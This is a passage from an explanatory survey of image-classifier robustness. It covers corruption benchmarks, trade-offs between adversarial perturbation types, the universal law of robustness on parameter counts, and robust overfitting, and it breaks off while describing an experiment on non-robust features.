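Yin and colleagues then mapped each network's errors by adding a single wave pattern of fixed ℓ2 norm to 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images, recording the error rate, and repeating this for every frequency and direction. A network with ordinary training made many errors at all but the lowest frequencies. Two others, one trained on images with added Gaussian noise and one trained adversarially, did far better at high frequencies but slightly worse at the lowest. When the team confined stronger noise to the lowest frequencies, the ordinary network had less than half the error rate of either of the other two.

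The paper's explanation is that noise makes fine detail unreliable during training, so the network learns to depend on coarse patterns, which fog alters. Adversarial perturbations also shifted toward coarse patterns. Those for the ordinary network had a large high-frequency component, while those for the adversarially trained network were mostly low-frequency, as photographs are.

A fourth network used AutoAugment, a recipe of random image transformations that an earlier search had tuned for accuracy on unaltered images. Yin and colleagues removed its brightness and contrast changes, because they tested all four networks on CIFAR-10-C, the CIFAR-10 counterpart of ImageNet-C, which includes both. These are some of the accuracies, averaged over five levels of severity:

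| Test images | Ordinary | Noise-trained | Adversarially trained | AutoAugment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 96% | 94% | 87% | 97% |
| Fog | 90% | 72% | 73% | 95% |
| Contrast | 82% | 57% | 77% | 95% |
| Shot noise | 68% | 92% | 83% | 78% |
| Glass blur | 57% | 80% | 80% | 76% |
| Average of 15 corruptions | 77% | 83% | 81% | 86% |

Noise training looks like a clear trade-off between kinds of robustness. Accuracy rose 24 points on shot noise but fell 18 on fog and 25 on contrast. The same pattern appears on ImageNet, where noise training lowered accuracy in fog from 57% to 47%. AutoAugment instead raised it to 65%.

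The case of adversarial training is less clear, because some of the accuracy it loses is lost on all images. The adversarially trained network is five points less accurate than the ordinary network on images with altered contrast, but nine points less accurate on unaltered images. Changing the contrast therefore lowers its accuracy by 10 points, compared with 14 for the ordinary network. By this measure, adversarial training made the network less sensitive to fourteen of the fifteen corruptions. The exception was fog, which lowered accuracy by 15 points instead of 6.

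AutoAugment doesn't fit the pattern. It improved accuracy on unaltered images and on every corruption except pixelation, where accuracy fell by 2.5 points. The search that produced it selected only for accuracy, so this is also a case in which optimizing for accuracy made a network more robust.

### The attempt to cure fog with fog-like noise

If frequency were the whole explanation, training on low-frequency noise should help with fog. Yin and colleagues tested this with "fog noise", random noise that has the same average strength as fog at each frequency. The resulting network did become more robust to low-frequency wave patterns, but it did worse in fog:

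| Severity of fog | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 96% | 95% | 94% | 91% | 74% |
| Training on fog noise | 91% | 87% | 81% | 72% | 46% |

Low and high frequencies do not seem to be interchangeable. Photographs carry most of their information in low frequencies, so a network can learn to ignore fine detail but has much less information left if it ignores the coarse pattern. Another likely reason is that fog, unlike random noise, washes out the image in a coherent way. Two disturbances can have equal strength at every frequency and still look quite different.

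Training on a different low-frequency disturbance did help. In *Improving robustness against common corruptions with frequency biased models*, Saikia, Schmid and Brox (2021) fine-tuned a network on images with altered contrast, and it improved on fog, frost and brightness without losing accuracy on clean images. It also improved on some kinds of noise but got worse on blur. A simple trade-off between low and high frequencies would not produce that result.

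### Adding up the fifteen corruptions

The full results of Yin and colleagues allow a rough check of conservation. In the feedback law, the logarithm of the sensitivity averages out to zero. The nearest equivalent for a classifier is the average

$$\frac{1}{15}\sum_{k=1}^{15}\ln\frac{E_k}{E_k^{\text{ordinary}}},$$

where $E_k$ is the network's error rate on corruption *k* and the denominator is the ordinary network's. With logarithms, halving one error rate exactly offsets doubling another. If training only moved errors around in this sense, the average would be zero.

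For example, noise training raises the error rate in fog from 10.0% to 28.1%, which contributes +1.03. It lowers the error rate on shot noise from 32.3% to 7.7%, which contributes −1.44. The table gives the averages for all five tested alternatives to ordinary training. Two of them filter the input, one removing high frequencies (low-pass) and the other low frequencies (high-pass).

| Network | Average over 15 corruptions | Average without the 3 noise corruptions | Corruptions with more errors than before |
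|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained | −0.07 | +0.04 | 7 |
| Noise-trained | −0.28 | −0.04 | 6 |
| Low-pass filter | −0.27 | −0.29 | 3 |
| AutoAugment | −0.52 | −0.48 | 1 |
| High-pass filter | +0.36 | +0.36 | 15 |

An average of −0.52 means that AutoAugment's error rates are typically 40% lower than the ordinary network's. Noise training typically lowers error rates by 24% and adversarial training by 7%, while the high-pass filter raises them by 43%. All these networks have the same basic architecture and learned from the same photographs, so robustness is not strictly conserved across these corruptions. A network can improve on nearly all of them at once, or get worse on all of them.

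The second column of numbers gives more support to conservation, the idea that training moves errors from one place to another. The gain from noise training comes almost entirely from three corruptions that are themselves kinds of noise. Across the other twelve corruptions, its gains and losses nearly cancel, as do those of adversarial training. Conservation is therefore a fair description of what these two methods do.

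Whether adversarial training does better or worse than ordinary training also depends on how one averages. Yin and colleagues report the mean corruption error (mCE), the plain average of the error ratios as a percentage. Adversarial training has higher average accuracy than ordinary training, but its mCE of 108 is worse. AutoAugment, with an mCE of 64, does much better by every averaging method.

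### What fifteen corruptions cannot show

The feedback law covers every frequency, but a benchmark includes only the corruptions its makers thought of, so a network could do better on all fifteen and worse on one that wasn't tested. Yin and colleagues' map of wave patterns shows that AutoAugment has at least some losses of this kind, at frequencies where a network trained with it is less robust than the ordinary network.

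They also trained networks on all the corruptions but one and tested them on the one left out. These networks made fewer errors than ordinarily trained ones on twelve of the thirteen corruptions tested. But most of the thirteen closely resemble others in the set. Accuracy on shot noise rose from 68% to 93%, for example, but the network had already trained on speckle noise, which is similar. Fog and brightness resemble fewer of the others, and accuracy on them changed by less than one point, rising for fog and falling for brightness.

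In *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, Mintun (2021) mapped image transformations so that similar-looking ones were close together, and found that transformations used in training help most with corruptions near them. Recent augmentation methods did much worse on test corruptions chosen to look unlike those in ImageNet-C.

A newer method improved robustness to one set of corruptions but barely changed robustness to another, and it slightly reduced accuracy on clean images. *Suppress and Diversify* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) selects and varies the parts of a network whose output changes least under corruption. Adding this method to four existing training methods lowered the mCE on ImageNet-C by 2.6 to 4.7 points. On ImageNet-C̄, a benchmark of corruptions chosen to be unlike those in ImageNet-C, the changes ranged from a 0.3-point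 improvement to a 0.6-point deterioration. Accuracy on clean images fell by 1.3 to 1.8 points.

Even the original fifteen corruptions may no longer be unexpected for models trained on images from the web. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, easily found noisy, blurred and foggy pictures in LAION, a public collection of web images on which many models are trained, so they designed six distortions that are unlikely to occur there. These include rebuilding a picture as a mosaic of other pictures and cutting it into bent vertical lines. Models that all did fairly well on ImageNet-C differed widely on the new distortions. The accuracies of nine models trained on LAION had a standard deviation of about 27 points, compared with about 10 on other common benchmarks.

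Li and colleagues also tested 19 people in a laboratory, and the best models matched or beat the best human participants. This counts against the idea that models that become robust to familiar corruptions become unusually weak against everything else. However, neither the six artificial distortions nor the fifteen common ones cover every possible disturbance.

### Attacks that no classifier can withstand together

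Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, call two types of perturbation mutually exclusive if no classifier can achieve a useful average error against them. With two equally common classes, this means that every classifier has an average error of at least one half, which is no better than always giving the same answer. Showing this takes a theorem, because a benchmark cannot test every classifier.

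They prove that such pairs exist in the task of Tsipras and colleagues, which has one strong feature and many faint ones. One attacker can change every feature by up to 2η (an ℓ∞ limit), which is enough to reverse all the faint features. The other can make changes that total at most 2 across all features (an ℓ1 limit). That is enough to turn the strong feature from +1 to −1, but it makes little difference when spread over hundreds of faint features.

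The two attacks can make opposite classes look the same. An ℓ∞ attack on inputs of class +1 makes the faint features indicate −1, while the strong feature still indicates +1 as often as before. An ℓ1 attack on inputs of class −1 reverses the strong feature, so that it indicates +1 just as often, while the faint features still indicate −1. Both attacks produce the same distribution of inputs, so the classifier must treat the two groups alike. If it predicts +1 for a share *q* of each group, its error rate is 1 − *q* on the inputs from class +1 and *q* on those from class −1.

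These two error rates add up to 1. So do the error rates for the opposite pair, in which the ℓ∞ attacker starts with class −1 and the ℓ1 attacker with class +1. Averaging over the classes gives

$$\text{error under } \ell_\infty + \text{error under } \ell_1 \ge 1.$$

The inequality allows for attackers who have a better strategy than this one. The average of the two error rates is therefore at least one half for any classifier, no matter how much data it has.

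With 900 faint features and η = 0.1, averaging the faint features gives 99.8% accuracy under the ℓ1 attack and 0.1% under the ℓ∞ attack. Using the strong feature alone gives 0% under ℓ1 and 95% under ℓ∞. Training can determine which attack the classifier withstands, but the error rates under the two attacks provably add up to at least 100 percentage points.

This trade-off depends on the sizes of the attacks. If the ℓ1 attacker's budget were less than 1, it could not reverse the strong feature, and a classifier using only that feature would be 95% accurate against both attackers. Tramèr and Boneh prove a similar result for ℓ∞ attacks combined with small rotations and shifts of the image. In their model, a shift hides the strong feature among the faint ones. The lower limit on average error approaches one half as the number of possible hiding places grows.

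### How much the attacks conflict on real images

In the same paper, Tramèr and Boneh measured the conflict on images. They first trained separate networks, each against a single type of attack. They then trained one network against several types, using whichever attack raised the loss most for each image. If the types didn't conflict, this network could be as robust to each attack as the network trained against that attack alone.

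On CIFAR-10, the specialists reached 71.0% against ℓ∞ attacks and 66.2% against ℓ1 attacks, for an average of 68.6%. The combined network averaged 64.1%. It classified 61.1% of images correctly when the attacker could choose either type, about five points below the best result possible given the specialists' accuracies. The shortfall was 7.6 points for ℓ∞ attacks and rotations on MNIST. Tramèr and Boneh report that error usually rises by 5 to 10 points.

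That loss is real, but it is small compared with what the theorem would require if these attacks were mutually exclusive on photographs. Some of it may not come from a conflict between the attacks. The combined CIFAR-10 networks had 100% accuracy on the training images, so they could fit both types of attack there but failed to generalize to new images. More data eased the same problem in adversarial training against a single attack.

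The results also show that training against one attack can improve robustness to another. The ordinary network had 0% accuracy against both ℓ∞ and ℓ1 attacks, so it had no robustness to lose. Training against ℓ1 attacks alone raised accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks to 53.4%.

Results on MNIST were much worse when the attacker could use the ℓ1, ℓ2 or ℓ∞ norm. The combined network reached only about 50% accuracy under these attacks, partly because it had learned to ignore pixel values below a threshold. Ignoring them stops ℓ∞ attacks but makes the gradient useless for finding ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks, so during training the network appeared robust to those attacks when it wasn't.

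In *A Closer Look at Robustness to L-infinity and Spatial Perturbations*, Rowe, Thérien and colleagues (2022) let an attacker rotate and shift an image and then add an ℓ∞ perturbation. They compared several versions of TRADES on CIFAR-10. The mixed version in the table below trains on pixel changes, rotations and shifts, or both together, chosen at random.

| Training | Unaltered | ℓ∞ attack | Rotation and shift | Both together |
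|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.7% | 0.0% | 25.9% | 0.0% |
| Against ℓ∞ attacks | 84.9% | 53.0% | 18.5% | 3.5% |
| Against rotation and shift | 94.9% | 0.0% | 82.0% | 0.0% |
| Mixed | 83.7% | 49.5% | 76.0% | 35.3% |

Training against ℓ∞ attacks alone lowered accuracy under rotation and shift by about seven points, so gaining robustness to one disturbance did reduce robustness to the other. But a network trained against both was only 3.5 points less accurate under ℓ∞ attacks than the one trained against ℓ∞ attacks alone, and 57 points more accurate under rotation and shift. Training against rotation and shift also slightly raised accuracy on unaltered images.

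### Evidence from newer and larger models

Most of these experiments used networks trained from scratch on small images. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) instead adapted 40 pretrained models to six datasets with few training images. It used two forms of adversarial training and three ways of updating the weights, for 1,440 combinations. The adversarial training used only ℓ∞ attacks. The study then measured each adapted model's accuracy on clean images, under ℓ∞, ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks, and under common corruptions, for a total of 7,200 measurements.

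For the most fully trained models, the correlations between accuracies under different conditions had an average absolute value of 0.795. A strong trade-off would raise this average as much as strong agreement would, so the average alone doesn't show that models that do well under one condition also do well under the others. But five conditions cannot all trade off strongly against each other. If they split into two opposed groups, at most six of the ten pairs could have strong negative correlations, and the rest would be positive.

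Other results in the study make it more likely that robustness to one disturbance accompanies robustness to others. On two of the datasets, the best models were over 80% accurate under all five conditions. The correlation was also higher among large models (0.850) than among small ones (0.611), as one would expect if small models had to specialize. But the study compares models that differ in size and pretraining, and a better model may be better at everything. A strict test of whether gaining one kind of robustness reduces another would have to hold size and pretraining constant.

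*Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) measured how far nine common perturbations moved the embeddings of six large pretrained models from OpenAI's CLIP family and Meta's DINO v2 family. An embedding is the list of numbers a model produces from an image, which other programs can use for classification and other tasks. In a comparison of two models of the same size and architecture, one from each family, DINO v2 was more stable under six of the perturbations, including JPEG compression, fog and noise, and CLIP was more stable under the other three, including defocus blur.

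The two models learned from different images by different methods, so the apparent exchange between them doesn't show that either gave up one kind of robustness to gain another. In a comparison of ImageNet classifiers built on these families, the more accurate one, at 86.6%, lost fewer points than the other, at 68.4%, under all nine perturbations. Its largest loss was 4.4 points, from defocus blur, and it lost only half a point from fog. The classifiers differ in size and in whether they used ImageNet labels, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of accuracy, but it does make it hard to argue that accurate models must be fragile to some common perturbation.

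Narrow methods still improve robustness to some disturbances while reducing it for others. *Mimicking Human Visual Development for Learning Robust Image Representations* (2025) uses a training schedule of blurred images inspired by how human sight develops. On CIFAR-10, the method helped with most kinds of noise, blur and weather but did worse than ordinary training on brightness and contrast, much as noise training had in 2019.

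### Moving errors and removing them

The most direct test of whether repairing a network for one corruption makes it worse on others comes from *AR2* (Zhang, Wang and Zhao, 2025). Zhang, Wang and Zhao made fifteen copies of one trained network and repaired each for a different corruption. The repair trains a copy to respond to the same regions of an image whether or not the image is corrupted, then fine-tunes it on clean and corrupted images. Testing each copy on the other fourteen corruptions gives 210 comparisons. If total robustness were fixed, most of these should show losses.

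On CIFAR-10-C, repairing a model for one disturbance made it worse on another in only 7 of 210 cases. All seven involved repairs for contrast or fog, which fits the finding that low-frequency disturbances are harder to train for. On ImageNet-C, it made the model worse in 72 cases, about a third of the total, and the error measure rose by an average of 0.84 points in those cases.

The difference between the datasets may reflect how good the original networks were. The CIFAR-10 network had a clean error rate of 8.6%, which is high for that dataset, and all fifteen repairs lowered it. A network that far from optimal can improve in many ways at once. The ImageNet network started at 23.9%, and most repairs raised this slightly. Losses of robustness to other disturbances were also more common on ImageNet, as one would expect of a network closer to the limit of what it can do with its data. These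 losses were small and occurred in a minority of cases.

Varied training does better than a single repair. Saikia and colleagues averaged the outputs of two networks, one specialized in high-frequency corruptions and the other in low-frequency corruptions. Each specialist has its own weaknesses, but on ImageNet the pair had a clean error rate of 22.7% and an mCE of 47.9, compared with 24.0% and 51.9 for a pair without the specialization. Like adding firebreaks to the forest, this uses more resources, since two networks need twice the computation of one.

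A single network can also improve across the whole range of frequencies. *Fourier-Based Augmentations for Improved Robustness and Uncertainty Calibration* (Soklaski, Yee and Tsiligkaridis, 2022) adds wave patterns of all frequencies to the image transformations used in AugMix. AugMix is a training method that combines randomly transformed copies of each image and penalizes the network if its predictions for them differ. The table gives error rates on CIFAR-10. The last two rows cover every wave pattern at a fixed strength.

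| Test images | Ordinary | AugMix | AugMix with waves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 5.7% | 5.1% | 5.2% |
| Common corruptions | 27.0% | 10.9% | 9.9% |
| Wave patterns, average | 46% | 28% | 9% |
| Wave patterns, worst | 88% | 83% | 15% |

This is the closest test yet of the feedback law on a classifier, because the waves cover every frequency and are weighted equally. Errors fell across the whole range. Even on waves twice as strong as any used in training, the average error was 19%, compared with 68% for the ordinary network. The network lost some of AugMix's robustness to contrast changes and impulse noise, but its overall error on common corruptions still fell.

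The total amount of robustness measured on photographs is therefore not fixed, although narrow training does move errors from one disturbance to another, with fog as the clearest case. Ordinary networks are much less robust than they could be, and varied training can close much of the gap with the same architecture and photographs. It adds information about which changes leave the label the same. AutoAugment and AugMix also improved accuracy on unaltered images, so the networks they replaced had not reached a point where more robustness requires less accuracy.

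## How many parameters a smooth fit to the data needs

The closest thing in a neural network to the limited firebreaks in the optimized forest may be the number of parameters. Bubeck and Sellke (2021) prove in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* that fitting noisy data smoothly takes many more parameters than just fitting it. If this applies to real data, some models are fragile because they are too small.

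### The law and its assumptions

A function is smooth if its Lipschitz constant *L* is small. Suppose a classifier decides by the sign of its output, and its output for some image is 1. An attacker then has to move the image by at least 1/*L* to change the answer, so a small *L* guarantees robustness. A large *L* does not necessarily mean the classifier is fragile, because the function may be steep only in regions that contain no images.

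The law concerns *n* training examples, each with *d* input values and a label between −1 and 1. The inputs are scaled to a typical length of about 1. Each label is the sum of a predictable part, which depends on the input, and random noise with variance σ². A model that knew the predictable part exactly would have a mean squared error of about σ² on the training data. A model with a lower error, σ² − γ, must have fitted some of the noise. Bubeck and Sellke prove that, with high probability, every such model with *p* parameters has

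$$L\ \gtrsim\ \frac{\gamma}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}},$$

where ≳ leaves out constant and logarithmic factors. With one parameter per example, *L* must be at least of order √*d*. Keeping *L* constant as the data grow takes about *nd* parameters.

The theorem needs three assumptions:

- The labels contain noise. Without it, they might follow a smooth rule that a small model can represent exactly.
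- The inputs satisfy isoperimetry, which means that any smooth function has nearly the same value on almost all of them. The chance that its output differs from its average by *t* or more is at most 2exp(−*dt*²/2*cL*²), where *c* is a constant. With *d* = 1,000 and *c* = *L* = 1, fewer than one input in 100 million gives an output more than 0.2 from the average. High-dimensional Gaussian data satisfy this condition, and the theorem also allows a mixture of several such clouds.
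- The parameters have a limited size, and a small change in them makes only a small change in the function. Otherwise, a single number with enough digits could encode a vast collection of functions.

### Why a small class rarely contains a smooth fit

The idea of the proof is easiest to see when the labels are coin tosses, +1 or −1. Suppose a smooth function is chosen before the data arrive, and its average output is zero or less. To fit an example with label +1, its output must be at least 1 above its average. By isoperimetry, the chance of this is at most about exp(−*d*/*L*²), ignoring constants. About half the examples have this label, and they are independent, so the chance that the function fits all of them is at most about exp(−*nd*/*L*²). If the average is positive, the same argument works with the label −1.

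A model class offers many functions to choose from. If it contains *N* functions with Lipschitz constants of at most *L*, the chance that at least one of them fits is no more than

$$N\exp\!\left(-\frac{nd}{L^2}\right).$$

For this to be appreciable, log *N* must be at least about *nd*/*L*². Suppose there are 1,000 examples in 100 dimensions and each of the *p* parameters can take 1,000 values, so log *N* is about 7*p*. A fit with *L* = 5 then needs about 600 parameters, while one with *L* = 1 needs about 14,000. Real parameters vary continuously, but they can be replaced with a fine grid in the proof because nearby settings give nearly the same function.

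When the labels are partly predictable, a model's training error can fall below the noise level only if its outputs are correlated with the noise. A smooth function has nearly the same output everywhere, so it is unlikely to match noise that varies at random from one example to the next. The rest of the argument is the same.

The proof covers every function in the class, whatever method produced it. Training a large network and then training a small one to imitate it doesn't avoid the law, unless the large network is exponentially large. If most of a model's parameters are zero, only the nonzero ones count, up to a logarithmic factor.

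Bubeck and Sellke also show that about *nd* parameters are enough. Their model stores every training input and its label, which takes *n*(*d* + 1) numbers, and places a smooth bump at each input with the label as its height. This works because random points in high dimensions are far enough apart. The result is a smooth lookup table that fits the training data perfectly but outputs zero for any input far from the training examples, so a smooth fit can be useless on new data.

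### MNIST as a rough check

Mądry and colleagues adversarially trained a series of MNIST networks, doubling the width of each layer at every step. Bubeck and Sellke read the results as a jump in robust accuracy from about 10%, which is no better than guessing, to about 90% at around 2 × 10⁵ parameters. Robust accuracy then rose to about 95% at 3 × 10⁶. (The largest network has the same layers as the one that scored 89.3% under the strongest attack, so the 95% must be for a weaker attack.)

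MNIST has 60,000 training images of 784 pixels, but handwritten digits vary in far fewer than 784 independent ways. Published estimates of this effective dimension are slightly above 10. Bubeck and Sellke allow for 15 to 150, because data confined to a small region can behave as if they had more dimensions. The law then suggests that a smooth fit needs 10⁶ to 10⁷ parameters, compared with only tens of thousands under the old rule of one parameter per example.

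They call this comparison highly speculative. The law is about training error and Euclidean distance, but the experiment measured accuracy on new images under ℓ∞ attacks. It is also unclear what counts as noise in MNIST, though they suggest counting the few percent of images that good models get wrong.

That choice matters more than their estimate shows. Since γ cannot exceed σ², the factor γ/σ is at most σ, and a model with *L* = 1 needs only about σ²*nd* parameters. This makes sense because only wrongly labelled examples force a model to be rough. If 2% of labels in a two-class task are wrong, σ² is about 0.08, and the estimate for MNIST falls to between 7 × 10⁴ and 7 × 10⁵. The observed jump, at around 2 × 10⁵, is within this lower range but below the original one, so the comparison doesn't test the law very precisely.

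The theorem shows how the required number of parameters grows with the data, but its constants are too small to give a usable figure for a particular dataset. Peter (2026) works them out in *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* and gets a factor of 1/512 in front of the square root. For MNIST with 60,000 parameters, this puts the lower bound on the Lipschitz constant below 0.06, even with all 784 dimensions and the largest possible γ. Any function that outputs both −1 and +1 on inputs of length 1 already has a Lipschitz constant of at least 1.

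### ImageNet and the size of robust models

Bubeck and Sellke guessed that a good robust model for ImageNet would need 10¹⁰ to 10¹¹ parameters. They estimated that the networks then trained for robustness had 10⁸ to 10⁹, and raised the possibility that robust ImageNet models were lacking simply because networks were too small.

Their guess depends heavily on two inputs. They used 14 million images, which is the size of the full ImageNet collection, while the usual version with 1,000 classes has about 1.3 million. They also took the effective dimension to be about a hundredth of the number of input values, although they cite a published estimate of only 40. Other combinations give very different answers:

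| Training images | Effective dimension | Parameters suggested by *nd* |
|---|---|---|
| 14 million | 700 to 7,000 | 10¹⁰ to 10¹¹ |
| 14 million | 40 | 6 × 10⁸ |
| 1.3 million | 700 to 7,000 | 10⁹ to 10¹⁰ |
| 1.3 million | 40 | 5 × 10⁷ |

Robust models have become much more accurate under attack with parameter counts well below the top of this range. *When Adversarial Training Meets Vision Transformers* (2022) adversarially trained two transformers with nearly 90 million parameters each. ViT-B reached 34.6% accuracy under AutoAttack with ε = 4/255, and Swin-B reached 38.6%. The most robust ImageNet model in Bunzel's comparison, from 2024, scored 62.1% under the same attack. It is a Swin-L with about 200 million parameters, a fiftieth of 10¹⁰.

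This doesn't refute the guess, because a model that fails on more than a third of attacked images isn't the smooth fit that the law describes. But doubling the number of parameters can hardly explain most of a gain of more than 20 points. Training methods also matter, since the 2022 paper's method raised ViT-B from 28.8% to 34.6% without making it larger.

More direct comparisons of network size support the law when the networks are adversarially trained. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016) found that larger networks were consistently more robust to one-step attacks, and usually to iterative ones. The larger CIFAR-10 networks described earlier also did better on the same generated images.

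With ordinary training, size alone helps much less. Mądry and colleagues had found that larger networks resisted one-step attacks better. But *Towards Understanding Adversarial Examples Systematically* (2019) tested wider versions of a small network against a stronger attack, which uses optimization to search for a small input change that causes an error, and found that the wider networks were more vulnerable.

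*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) seems to contradict this. It found that, across models from ResNet50 to the much larger DINOv2-G, a tenfold increase in parameters lowered the average success rate of attacks by about 13 points. The attacks in that average were random perturbations, masks, inserted objects, common corruptions and artistic renderings of the classes. The result is weak evidence about Lipschitz constants because none of these attacks searches for the worst change to an image.

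### Other data, other models and new inputs

Photographs may not satisfy isoperimetry. Wu, Huang and Zhang (2023), in *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry*, drop this assumption and prove that for any data in a bounded region, *L* must be at least of order √(*n*/*p*). This bound lacks the factor *d*, so it rules out fewer small models. They suggest that *n* parameters may be enough for some data and say that networks with 10⁷ to 10⁸ parameters can fit ImageNet robustly. But a weaker lower bound cannot show that smaller models succeed because, as they acknowledge, having enough parameters is necessary for a smooth fit but not sufficient.

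A second theorem by Wu and colleagues covers models of any size. If a bounded region contains enough noisy examples, some with different labels must lie close together, so any function that fits them has to be steep. The resulting lower bound on *L* is of order *n*^(1/*d*), which grows very slowly with *n* unless the data have few dimensions. For a million examples in 15 dimensions, it is about 2.5.

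Wu and colleagues conclude that too much data can hurt robustness and suggest that a smaller training set may sometimes help. This is poor advice for CIFAR-10, where hundreds of millions of generated images produced the most robust networks. The network that held the robustness record in 2024 has only about one parameter per generated image, far fewer than a smooth fit to noisy labels would need. This is probably because a network trained on so many images never fits most of the noise in their labels, in which case the law doesn't apply to it.

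Researchers have relaxed the law's other assumptions. Bubeck and Sellke extend the law from squared error to other smooth losses. They also show that a three-layer network can violate it if the weights may be arbitrarily large, which left open whether a two-layer network can too. *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* (Shmalo, 2026) proves that it cannot, at least with ReLU and other piecewise linear activation functions. Each neuron in such a network creates a fold in the output, and folds in different places cannot cancel each other, so if the whole function is smooth, every fold must be gentle, whatever the weights. Peter extends the law to data with heavier tails, clusters that differ in spread, models with several outputs, and examples that depend on the ones before them.

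Classifiers need a different measure of smoothness, because dividing a network's output by ten reduces its Lipschitz constant tenfold without changing how it classifies any input. *The Price of Robustness* instead uses the average distance from an input to the nearest one that the classifier labels differently. The paper proves that this distance is at most of order √(*p*/*nd*) for a classifier that fits noise, so large distances again require about *nd* parameters. This result also applies to typical inputs, whereas the original law could hold because the function is steep in a single place.

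The same paper trained networks of different widths on CIFAR-10 until they classified at least 99% of the training images correctly. The average distance grew with width and then levelled off. These networks classified only about half of the test images correctly, so they were far from the best possible classifier, where one would expect the distance to stop growing. Something else must have limited it.

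It is harder to connect the law with robustness on new data, which Bubeck and Sellke call a "fantastic open problem". More, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Does Order Matter*, compare a model's worst-case loss on training data with its worst-case loss on new data. For attacks of size ρ, they prove that the gap is at least

$$\sigma^2-\big(\sqrt{\text{training error}}+L\rho\big)^2.$$

With σ² = 0.08, a perfect fit, *L* = 1 and ρ = 0.1, the gap is at least 0.07. Without an attack, the same formula gives 0.08, so the gap is mostly the ordinary effect of fitting noise. More and colleagues then derive a lower limit on *L* of the same order as Wu and colleagues' *n*^(1/*d*). For functions with small loss, the limit also depends on the size of the attack. Neither result involves the number of parameters, so it remains open whether a larger model will be more robust on new data.

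### Stopping before the network fits the noise

The law applies only to models that fit the noise, so a model can be both small and smooth if training stops when the error reaches σ². Bubeck and Sellke point this out and say that experiments by Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, confirmed it.

Ordinary networks usually keep improving on test images, or at least don't get worse, when training continues for a long time. Rice and colleagues found that adversarially trained networks behave differently. Their accuracy on attacked test images peaks soon after the first cut in the learning rate, then falls while the loss on attacked training images continues to improve. These are the results for ℓ∞ attacks:

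| Dataset | Attack size ε | Best accuracy under attack | Accuracy under attack at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 8/255 | 61.0% | 54.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 56.8% | 48.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 28.1% | 21.4% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 37.3% | 14.5% |

Test results can't fairly be used to choose when to stop training, but 1,000 held-out training images were enough to find a stopping point almost as good as the best one.

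Most of the apparent advantage of TRADES over the original adversarial training came from when training stopped. TRADES had reached 56.6% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10, which people saw as a clear improvement, but that figure came from a network saved partway through training. When Rice and colleagues ran TRADES to the end, its accuracy under attack fell to 49.4%. With the same architecture and attack, the original method reached 57.7% when stopped early.

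They also tried penalties on large weights, several ways of altering the training images, and adding 500,000 unlabelled images. Only the unlabelled images, combined with early stopping, did clearly better than early stopping alone, raising the best accuracy of a smaller network from 53.3% to 59.8%.

These experiments show that early stopping works, but they are weak evidence for the law's explanation of why. Rice and colleagues didn't measure Lipschitz constants or label noise. They also found that wider networks were more robust overall but lost about as much robustness as narrow ones when training continued. If a shortage of parameters caused the decline, a wide enough network should avoid it. The Wide ResNet they used on CIFAR-10 has about 36 million parameters, several times *nd* for an effective dimension of up to 150, and it still overfitted.

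### Scarce parameters and scarce firebreaks

Parameters in the law are like firebreaks in the forest in that having more of them allows better protection, but the fragility has a different cause. In highly optimized tolerance (HOT), the planner creates a weakness by moving firebreaks to where sparks are likely, and an even layout with the same number of firebreaks doesn't have this weakness. In the law, a model is rough because it has too few parameters to fit the data smoothly at the required accuracy. Every set of parameters that reaches this accuracy has the same problem.

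Less optimization helps in one sense, because the law does not apply to a model whose training stops before it fits the noise. In the theorem's setting, leaving the noise unfitted does not sacrifice standard accuracy for robustness, because fitting noise in the training labels does not help a model predict new labels. The law also gives no reason to expect a model to withstand familiar disturbances but fail on unfamiliar ones, which is the most distinctive feature of HOT.

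Extra parameters remove this obstacle but don't guarantee robustness. Peter describes work on random-features models, in which training adjusts only the last layer and leaves the earlier weights random. These models remain fragile at any size, while a related type of model becomes robust once it has about *nd* parameters. Frei and colleagues' two-layer networks, described earlier, also stay fragile after ordinary training, whatever their size.

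Frank compares large neural networks with the control systems of living cells, which also have far more connections than an engineer would think necessary. For example, the activity of a single gene can depend on proteins that bind nearby, distant stretches of DNA, chemical marks and various RNAs. He attributes this to the decay of protected components described earlier. Once a cell's older parts have decayed behind a new safeguard, the cell can't lose that safeguard, because the older parts no longer work well enough alone. As this repeats, the wiring becomes deeper and denser.

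Frank notes that artificial networks with huge numbers of parameters often perform well on new data even when they overfit their training data. If dense wiring helps systems learn, he suggests, it may also have helped life adapt quickly to new conditions. This conjecture is about learning and doesn't show that densely wired systems withstand disturbances better. In Frank's account, robustness comes first and produces the extra wiring, whereas in Bubeck and Sellke's law a model needs the extra parameters before it can be robust. Engineers can also discard a design and start again, which evolution cannot do.

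## Classifiers that rely on invisible patterns, textures and backgrounds

Models of the same size can fit the same data by relying on different patterns. Some useful patterns are too faint for people to notice, like the 900 features in the task of Tsipras and colleagues, and a small perturbation can reverse them. Others, called shortcut features, are visible but incidental, like the water behind a duck. They predict the label in the training data but not when the model is used. If training for accuracy makes models depend on either kind of pattern, that would explain how this training makes them fragile.

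### Training on images with the wrong labels

To find out whether photographs contain useful non-robust features, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, tried to train a classifier on nothing else. The experiment has four steps:

1. Train an ordinary network on CIFAR-10.
2. Pick a target class for each training image and use PGD to alter the image until the network assigns it to that class.
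3. Replace the image's label with the target class.
4. Train a new network on the altered images and test it on unaltered ones with their correct labels.

The change to each image had an ℓ2 norm of at most 0.5. Spread evenly, a change of that size shifts each colour value by about two of its 256 brightness levels, so an altered picture of a dog still looks like a dog. To a person, the new training set looks like ordinary photographs with the wrong labels.

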